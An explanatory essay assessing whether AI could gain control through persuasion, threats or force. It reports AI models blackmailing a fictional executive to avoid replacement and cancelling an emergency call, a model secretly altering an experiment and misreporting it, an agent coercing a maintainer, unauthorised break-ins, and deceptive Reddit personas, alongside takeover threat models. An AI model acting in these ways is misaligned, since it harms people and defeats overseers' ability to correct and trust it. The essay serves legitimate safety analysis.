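In the quiz, some people followed Claude's advice only 10% of the time and others followed it every time. Much of that range is probably luck, because each person answered only ten questions. Claude argued for the wrong answer on about five of them. If everyone had been equally easy to mislead, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 24 percentage points between people in how often they followed that wrong advice. Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 32 points, so people do seem to differ in how easily Claude can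 mislead them, though by less than the raw range suggests.

No experiment has found a large group of people whom AI cannot persuade at all. But a group that shifts by 17 points on average can include individuals who would never give in, and a single short conversation is too noisy a measure to identify them. Researchers have also tested ordinary survey participants rather than generals, ministers or the staff of AI companies. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how people in those positions would respond.

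### How long the effect lasts

Much of AI's persuasive effect wears off. In the *Science* study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and about a third of the effect on American voters lasted that long. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers or AI, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

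How much this protects people depends on what the AI needs from them. If a guard gives an AI a password and regrets it a week later, the AI still has the password. A vote or a signed order can also outlast the opinion behind it. But an AI that relied on people's continuing support, as Hume thought all rulers must, would have to keep persuading them.

An AI that people used every day could talk to them many times, and those conversations might add up to a bigger change than any experiment has measured. They might also make people more suspicious. Over the ten questions of the quiz, Claude became less persuasive, while the human partners did not. About half of Claude's advice was deliberately wrong, so quiz takers had good reason to stop trusting it. An AI that told the truth 99 times out of 100 would give people much less reason to distrust it, and researchers have not tested how long people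 would keep trusting such an AI.

### From opinions to actions

An AI seeking control would need people to act, and people can agree with an argument without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a real name and email address on a separate website. The study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults.

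People who had talked to the persuasive AI were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and 19.7 points in the second. Unlike shifts in attitude, these figures can be read as numbers of people. In the second experiment, the AI produced about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people it talked to.

Across the models and instructions tested, how much the AI changed opinions was practically unrelated to how many signatures it produced. Concentrating on facts about the issue was the best way to change attitudes and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The most successful approach for getting signatures let the AI mix several techniques, including asking people to make a concrete plan and getting them to agree to one small commitment after another. The experiments could have missed a modest relation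 between the two effects, because one compared only 15 combinations of models and instructions and the other only eight strategies. Even so, a model's score in a debating experiment looks like a poor guide to what it can get people to do.

The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but those whose behaviour it changed were mostly existing supporters. An AI that needs helpers might therefore do better to look for people who already partly agree with it than to try to convert its opponents. For example, it could approach an engineer who has complained about its restrictions for a year rather than a colleague who thinks they are vital.

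AI also beat professionals at raising money. In the last of the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants gave about 7p more than the control group after talking to a canvasser, and 21p more after talking to AI.

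The sums were tiny, and people may give away a bonus more readily than money they already had. The effect also did not last. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on what they gave.

An AI that helps people choose may influence them even more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people picked one of several books, some of which were sponsored. If they had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Between 22% and 61% did, depending on how the system promoted those books. Little depends on which book a person picks, so these choices may resemble that of an official who follows a recommendation because it seems as good as any other.

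People were more careful when their reputation was at stake. Costello and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they were to share it. Three of the four models raised private belief in the theories, but none of them significantly increased the share of people willing to promote one in public. When the AI argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 percentage points. If people behave similarly towards an AI that wants power, it might win more silent sympathisers than open supporters. That would be enough if the AI only needed people to acquiesce.

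The most that anyone gave up in these experiments was a few pounds or an email address, and researchers could not ethically ask for much more. Nobody risked a job, broke a law or betrayed a colleague, so the experiments don't show whether AI could persuade people to do what a takeover would require of its key helpers.

### Willing listeners

Tadepalli's objection that study participants have agreed to read what the AI writes applies to all these experiments. That agreement cannot fully explain AI's success, since participants in the *Science* study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average. But they had already set the time aside, and the best alternative on the website was another paid study.

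Each conversation covered one topic and involved only the AI and one person. In an election or a boardroom, someone else would argue the other side. People may also have a reason to distrust the AI before it makes its case. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. As its title indicates, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. An opponent who could convince the public that an AI was biased might therefore make it less persuasive without answering any of its arguments.

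Other features of the experiments could make AI look less persuasive than a real system would be. The AI had a few minutes with a stranger, whereas an AI adviser or companion might have years. It could not bribe or threaten anyone, forge a message from their boss, or talk to their friends first. Stronger models are now available, although the results on model size suggest that greater scale alone would add only a few points.

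Researchers have also tested AI persuasion on people who did not know about it, to see what happens without a captive audience. One experiment took place on Reddit, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports another.

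## AI persuasion in everyday use

Most people use chatbots for help with things like recipes or spreadsheets, so a company that secretly wanted its chatbot to change their politics would first have to find a way to raise the subject. An unprompted turn to politics can be obvious, as it was in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

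Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot using models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks they paid people to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would become familiar with it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

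For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this at most once, in passing, and only when the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end of the eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view, as in a typical laboratory experiment.

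Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. When the researchers reduced the answers to a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

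### Why the quiet chatbot achieved so little

The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. The researchers had chosen the topic partly because it is relevant to everyday subjects such as jobs and rent, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

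Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of roughly two in the gap, and a factor of about five remains between the effects of a passing mention and an open conversation.

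Some of the remaining gap may be because the effect faded over time. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14. But these people had chosen what to talk about, so they may have differed from the others. Mentioning basic income more often didn't seem to help. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as the bottom third but were no more persuaded.

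A more likely reason is that the chatbot said so little about basic income. In a typical conversation where it raised the subject, it wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open one. Someone who asks for help with a budget may read a sentence about basic income without thinking about it. Persuasion therefore seems to require people to stay with a subject long enough to follow an argument.

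The same chatbot was more persuasive when people had a reason to pay attention. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with it and set it to present social media favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A company could make its chatbot argue harder, but more users would notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues say outsiders could detect such a campaign by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

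Real companies might have more or less success than this. The researchers paid people to have ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But they only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

The difference that matters most for a takeover may be who raises the subject. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change the public's views in passing, but weak evidence about officials who ask an AI for advice, because they would bring up the important decisions themselves.

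### The secret test on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone.

For each post, AI models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content. Some replies used only the post itself. Others also used an AI's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. A third set came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas.

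*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's write-up, reports that replies of the first kind earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised replies 18% and replies of the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human replies. Personalised replies did better than 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders. Guessing people's characteristics barely raised the success rate, which matches the laboratory results on tailoring.

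The AI also lied about who it was. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. It found that the AI claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 43% of them and appealed to experience it could not have had in about 65%.

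The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers argued that they couldn't have done the study if people had known, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

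404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow Reddit's rules. That advice was not binding. The researchers had falsely told one of their AI models that the users had agreed to take part. By late May they had apologised and said they would not publish the results, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

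### How far to trust the Reddit result

The reported success rates may be too high because the team discarded every post that someone later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. If people were more likely to delete a post when the discussion had annoyed them, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success.

Other figures allow a rough check. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts received 137 deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed examined comments from 1,515 discussions. If those two figures cover the same period, the AI earned about one delta for every 11 discussions it joined, or 9%. That is half the rate the write-up gives for the best version, but three times the human rate.

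Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, object that the team had no way to exclude bots and trolls, so the AI may sometimes have persuaded another AI. A delta is also a weak sign of a changed mind, because people lose nothing by giving one and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a week later.

The false identities make the result harder to interpret. A reply from a supposed trauma counsellor may persuade people because of her claimed job, and a human who invented the same job might have done just as well. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, since an AI attempting a takeover would probably lie too. This seems right, but such an AI would rarely find an audience that had asked strangers to change its mind.

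That invitation probably explains much of the difference between the two field experiments. The Reddit users had chosen the topic and wanted to read arguments about it, whereas the users in the eight-week experiment had come for something else. Both results fit the view that AI is persuasive when people are already willing to hear its arguments.

The Zurich team reported that no forum users said they suspected AI was writing the comments. But Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Alpert and Adams. An AI that ran thousands of fake accounts might therefore have more trouble with the website's detection software than with its users.

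### Where are the effects on politics?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can beat champion debaters, which suggests that campaigns and governments could use it to win votes. Tadepalli found no sign of this in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that Republicans would have outperformed the polls if the adverts had worked, but the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

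This is weaker evidence than it seems. Most AI-generated adverts are ordinary adverts made more cheaply, and they can't answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, so a one-point swing towards the Republicans could be hidden by a four-point error the other way.

His figures on chatbots that send text messages to voters are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the people it contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 people contacted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. Even if a fifth of those changed a vote, the campaign would gain three to seven votes. Shorter conversations might add a few more.

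Foreign propagandists have also had difficulty finding an audience. In its first report on covert influence campaigns, OpenAI described five that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models they used are now old, but better arguments would have made little difference without an audience.

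Oxford researcher Felix Simon also thinks that attention is a bigger obstacle than persuasiveness. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48–75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million could then persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That is a useful saving, but it would not enable one side to persuade a whole country.

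Linch reaches a similar conclusion about current systems, relying more on an overall impression of the real world than on the experiments. But Linch notes that experiments may understate what AI could do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits that a real manipulator would ignore.

### Four explanations

Inattention is the best-supported explanation for the missing effects, because the eight-week experiment measured both kinds of persuasion in the same people. Few people give a chatbot much opportunity to influence their politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

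Laboratory experiments may also overstate how persuasive AI is, but in a limited way. The open conversation at the end of the field experiment had a large effect on people who had been using an AI system for three months, so experience with AI does not seem to prevent such effects. But the effects fade, so a campaign that persuaded people in June might have little remaining effect by November.

The 2026 results are a poor guide to what campaigns will achieve in 2028, because campaigns have hardly tried the methods that work best in experiments. Only a few used chatbots to talk to voters, and the comparison with champion debaters came out just five months before the midterms. Campaigns may also find better ways to start conversations, for example through an app that people already use every day.

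Some effects could also be hidden. If both parties used equally good AI, their gains might cancel out. An effect of one percentage point could decide a close election, and nobody might be able to identify it afterwards. Tadepalli also leaves out AI that controls what a website recommends, which might influence people without any conversation.

For a takeover, the more important hidden effects would be on individuals. If an AI adviser changed one minister's mind about a defence contract, no election result or opinion poll would reveal it. The lack of visible effects on politics is therefore fairly good evidence that today's AI could not win over a majority by argument, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could influence a few key people.

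### Users who would not give up GPT-4o

A chatbot that has almost no effect on the average user can still matter a great deal to a few. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users liked GPT-4o's warm, flattering style and protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore the model for paying customers.

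In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users organised petitions and campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", but the company withdrew the model in February. That figure may understate how many people cared, since only paying customers could select GPT-4o by then. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

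The protesters delayed the withdrawal by six months but could not prevent it. Their first success was also easy for OpenAI to grant, because the model still existed and the people complaining were customers. A company would presumably be less accommodating if it thought a model was dangerous. But if it was unsure, angry customers might persuade it to leave the model on, and a six-month delay could be long enough to matter.

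There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings, and in April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model excessively flattering. Training that rewards approval can produce a chatbot that people become attached to, and those people may then defend it. This could give a model some protection from being switched off, even if it has no goal of its own.

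### Delusion and devotion

Some people have lost touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. In 2025 *The New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting the world's computers. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. He sent warnings to security experts and government agencies.

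Brooks finally asked Google's chatbot Gemini, which told him that his discovery was almost certainly not real. His case offers some support for the hope that rival AI systems could expose each other's falsehoods, but the correction took three weeks and depended on Brooks deciding to ask.

On Christmas Day 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his chatbot companion on the app Replika about his plan, and it had encouraged him. Chail was mentally ill and had his own motive, revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, so it is hard to say whether he would have gone without the chatbot's encouragement.

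In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages would amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Many of the people counted would have had psychosis or mania anyway, and the chatbot may have made some worse and had no effect on others. OpenAI also used automated methods to find rare signs in a huge number of conversations, so a small error rate could change the totals a great deal. The company has since replaced its models, and the rates may have changed.

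### Could these users help an AI to take over?

People this attached to an AI are too small a share of the general population to be the committed minority that could tip everyone else. In the naming experiment by Centola and his colleagues, minorities succeeded when they made up about a quarter of a group, whereas 0.15% is about one person in 670. Attached users could have a similar effect only where they are concentrated, as they are in online forums devoted to AI companions.

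An AI that needed only a few helpers would have better odds. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who all use ChatGPT and are typical of its users. In a given week, four or five of them would show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and about two would show signs of psychosis or mania. If any of the 3,000 could give the AI what it needed, four or five potential helpers might be enough.

Most such people, however, would not have the access an AI would need. A canteen worker who is attached to an AI can't copy the company's model to an outside server. If only 30 of the 3,000 employees could do that, the chance that at least one of them was strongly attached in a given week would be about 4%. People with delusions may also find that nobody takes them seriously. Brooks did everything he could to warn the authorities, but they did not act.

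These users also have no common purpose. A chatbot that flatters millions of people separately may tell one that he is a great mathematician and another that she is a prophet, and the two have no reason to work together. There have been small exceptions. In September 2025, Adele Lopez, who writes on the forum LessWrong, described people who published text meant to recreate their chatbot's personality in other people's chatbots, and who campaigned for the rights of AI. The "keep4o" protesters also coordinated, but they only wanted access to a product.

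No known AI has given its devoted users a shared plan. GPT-4o ran in a vast number of separate conversations, and what it said in each depended mostly on the user. To use its followers in a takeover, an AI would have to know who they were and where they worked, give them compatible instructions, and hide those instructions from the company that stored the conversations. A system with memory shared across users and permission to contact them first could do some of this. Developers could make this harder by keeping users' memories separate and by monitoring what the system says to employees in sensitive jobs.

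An AI that could choose its helpers would probably prefer a healthy, respected and skilled engineer to its most devoted users, because she would be much more useful. She might help just because the AI's advice had been right for two years. Estimates of how many people are deluded about or attached to an AI would not include her, and neither she nor her employer would see anything unusual in her following its advice.

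## What machines can already do by threat and force

An AI that could frighten or overpower people would not need an engineer's trust. AI systems can already write threats, break into computers and steer weapons to their targets. But they run on equipment that people build, power and repair, so what they could gain by threats and force depends partly on how long they could keep running without those people.

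### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known evidence that AI systems might threaten people comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that read a fictional company's emails and could send its own without approval. Alex was told to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shared it. Other emails showed that Johnson was having an extramarital affair.

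In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson 96 times without being told to, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 times each, and GPT-4o 15 times. Llama 4 Maverick never did, although a small change to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. In the original setup, it still did so in 37% of runs, down from 96%, when explicitly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

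In a more extreme test, Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the results cancelled it in more than half of their runs. An AI that controlled a safety system people relied on could kill someone this way without a robot or weapon.

### How much the contrived setting matters

One objection is that the researchers designed the story to end in blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind and that nobody could reach his superiors in time. Anthropic also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of its own models misbehave more often. It acknowledges that a model may have used the affair simply because details included in a story usually matter later.

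Later research partly supports this objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the Claude models of 2025 had learned to behave well mainly in chat and had little safety training for tasks that involved using tools. In the blackmail scenario, they probably fell back on what their training texts had taught them to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

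But a real executive would receive the same email whether or not the model was acting out a story. There is also some evidence that models did not misbehave only because they recognised a test. In 500 runs, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the about 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the about 324 runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

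The study is good evidence that many models of 2025 would threaten someone under the right conditions, but it provides little evidence about how often those conditions occur. Anthropic knew of no real case when it published the results. It also did not measure whether the threats would work, because Johnson was fictional. A real executive might confess to his wife, call the police or switch the system off early. Some models wasted their leverage. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash told every employee about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten Johnson with.

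### What newer models do

Some developers have since brought blackmail rates down sharply. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 rerun with 22 models from nine developers, found rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from the 4.6 and 4.7 generations, even when the prompt said no human would review their actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still blackmailed in 95% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. Adding safety instructions lowered the rate only to 73% for DeepSeek V3.2, but from 95% to 10% for the later DeepSeek V4 Flash.

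The low rates could mean that the models have become safer or better at recognising this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 of its runs. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of the experiment, which has been public since 2025.

At least part of the improvement is probably real. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated blackmail by training a model on scenarios like the test, but this did little to improve its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. They warn that such training can hide a problem without solving it. Training a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well on the test and better elsewhere. That material looked nothing like the blackmail scenario, so the model could not have learned just to recognise the test.

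Models that do not blackmail may still work against the people they serve. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a research agent disagreed with an experiment its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and let the team believe it had gone as planned. One other model secretly altered it once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs combined. The researchers adjusted the scenarios to find failures, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. Secret sabotage requires even less from people than blackmail does, because they have nothing to agree to or refuse.

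In February 2026 an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh by name after he rejected code it had submitted to a widely used program for drawing charts, which he helps maintain. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He did not reverse it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that a major news outlet covering the story misquoted him, apparently because another AI had invented the quotation.

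The agent had no secret to use against Shambaugh, and it published its attack at once, so he had little to gain by giving in. An agent that read a company's private messages would have more leverage. Companies increasingly give AI agents access to such messages, because an assistant that can't read email isn't much use. What an agent could get by blackmail would still depend on whose secrets it knew, and most people with embarrassing secrets control nothing an AI would need.

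### Break-ins in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into another AI company's systems on its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in which an agent tried to deceive real people, one of whom refused to approve its request.

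These incidents show that AI agents can act against outsiders without a willing human accomplice, but they are much weaker evidence that the agents wanted control. AISI concludes that its agent acted to complete its assigned task, and Anthropic found no evidence in its four cases that the agents had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Both organisations were testing the models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards switched off. AISI also could not tell how far its agent believed the situation was real.

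An AI can be hard to control even if it doesn't want power. Anthropic found that its models pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. A system with those habits might also resist people who got in the way of a larger task.

People could still stop the agents, but only once they noticed the behaviour, which could take days or months. AISI ended every run within about an hour of its first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic did not discover one of its incidents, from January, until August.

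### Drones and the people behind them

Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because a human would react too slowly. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the United Nations that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish whether anyone had died in such an attack.

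The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in the war in Ukraine. A human pilot steers most of these drones through a camera. On some, the pilot chooses the target and software guides the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%.

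Software can do the last step of an attack, but the earlier steps still take many people. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia. According to President Volodymyr Zelensky, the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took a year and a half to prepare. People had to build the drones, fit them with explosives, hide them in lorries and drive them close to the bases. The drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying, so an operation that needs many people may need only some of them to understand it.

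In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade assaulted Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones. Soldiers controlled the machines from a distance, and other people had to supply and repair them.

Most small attack drones fly for less than an hour and explode on impact. An AI that hacked into 1,000 of these could make at most 1,000 attacks, and only within range of where people had left them. That might be enough for a coup but not for an occupation, unless people kept delivering more drones or the AI also controlled factories that could run without human workers.

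Many governments say that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but fewer require a human to approve each attack. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This can include deciding in advance where and when a weapon may choose its own targets. Britain's similarly flexible standard is "context-appropriate human involvement". In December 2024, countries voted 166 to 3 for a United Nations resolution calling for further talks on autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but no such treaty is in force.

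The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. This was a political statement with no means of checking that either country complied.

Such rules bind armies, but an AI that had taken over a weapon would not have to follow them unless engineers had built them into the equipment, for example with a switch that the software cannot operate. Removing the pilot from a drone also removes someone who might refuse an order.

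### What an AI needs to keep running

An AI that won a battle would still need electricity. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that until robots are as dexterous and common as humans, a rogue AI would need people to act in the physical world, particularly to supply energy and hardware through human industry.

Electricity is the most urgent of these needs. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. If the grid fails, a data centre can typically run on diesel generators for a day or two before someone has to deliver more fuel. Gas power stations need a continuous supply of gas. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months without new fuel, but it needs trained operators throughout. Solar panels and batteries need less attention, so an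 AI planning to do without people might prefer them.

Chips last longer. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 chips, which faults interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly half. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, about 8% of the chips would fail in a year, and roughly two-thirds would still be working after five years.

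An AI with reliable power and cooling could keep many of its chips running for years without new ones. But a single broken pump or electrical transformer can stop thousands of working chips at once. In 2024, advisers to the US government reported that a new large transformer could take up to four years to arrive. An AI could stockpile spare parts, but it would need people or robots to install them.

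Replacing the chips themselves would be much harder. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and has more than 80,000 employees. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of machines that print the finest patterns. Installing one of ASML's newest machines has taken about 250 engineers six months. Thousands of other companies supply lenses, gases, chemicals and spare parts. An AI would need many of these companies to keep operating, though their employees wouldn't have to know who was buying the chips.

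### How much of this robots can do

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, fewer than one for every 700 workers in the world. Most are arms that repeat a task in a fixed place, such as welding car bodies. They are very useful in factories that people have arranged around them. In modern chip factories, for example, automatic carriers move nearly all the silicon wafers between machines, but human technicians still install the machines and repair unexpected faults.

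Robots shaped like people could work in places designed for people, but there are few of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025. In one of the longer trials, robots from the company Figure spent 11 months loading metal parts into a welding station at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts and that their forearms broke down most often. This work is much easier than finding a coolant leak behind a rack of servers, and people had to repair the forearms.

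Robot shipments are small but could grow quickly. They would pass 10 million a year in 2035 if they doubled every year from 2025, or in 2030 if they grew fivefold every year. Better AI could also make existing robots more capable. A forecast based only on how many robots there are, or only on what they can do today, could therefore be wrong by many years.

Bengio and colleagues' condition may also be stricter than necessary. An AI would not need robots to be as common as humans to keep just a few data centres and power stations running. It could have people build those sites to suit robots, with parts that slide out and lock into place, as warehouse owners already design shelves around their machines. The robots would then need less dexterity, though they would still have to repair one another and eventually make their own replacements.

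Until then, an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to keep people alive and working. The several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario could plan a war, but they could not replace an electrical transformer. This need for human labor restrains only an AI that cares about its own future and understands what it depends on. An AI that was willing to be destroyed, or that wrongly believed its robots were ready to take over the work, might attack anyway.

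An AI could also do harm while it still depends on people. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could pay people, hack infrastructure and influence leaders. It could use that influence to get more data centres and better robots.

### Who is indispensable now

The people who maintain the electricity supply and cooling could stop an AI soonest, since their absence would matter within days or even hours. Chip-makers and the engineers who supply them are harder to replace, but an AI might keep running for years without them. To use force, an AI would also need people to make, arm, move and repair weapons. Few of these people could stop an AI on their own, because most have colleagues who can do the same job and most companies have more than one site.

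These people could also keep an AI running without knowing it, because a power station supplies everyone connected to the grid. They could act as a check only if they found out that an AI was seeking control and could cut its power without also cutting off a hospital. Their refusal would be much more useful if large data centres had separate power lines and manual switches.

This dependence would probably show signs of ending. One would be a fall in the hours people work on site per megawatt of computing. If those hours stayed close to zero even during breakdowns, the technicians would have lost most of their leverage. Another would be robots that can make unplanned repairs at a power station they have not seen before. In armies, the sign would be drones that machines can arm, launch and maintain for months. Large stocks of spare parts next to automated sites would matter too.

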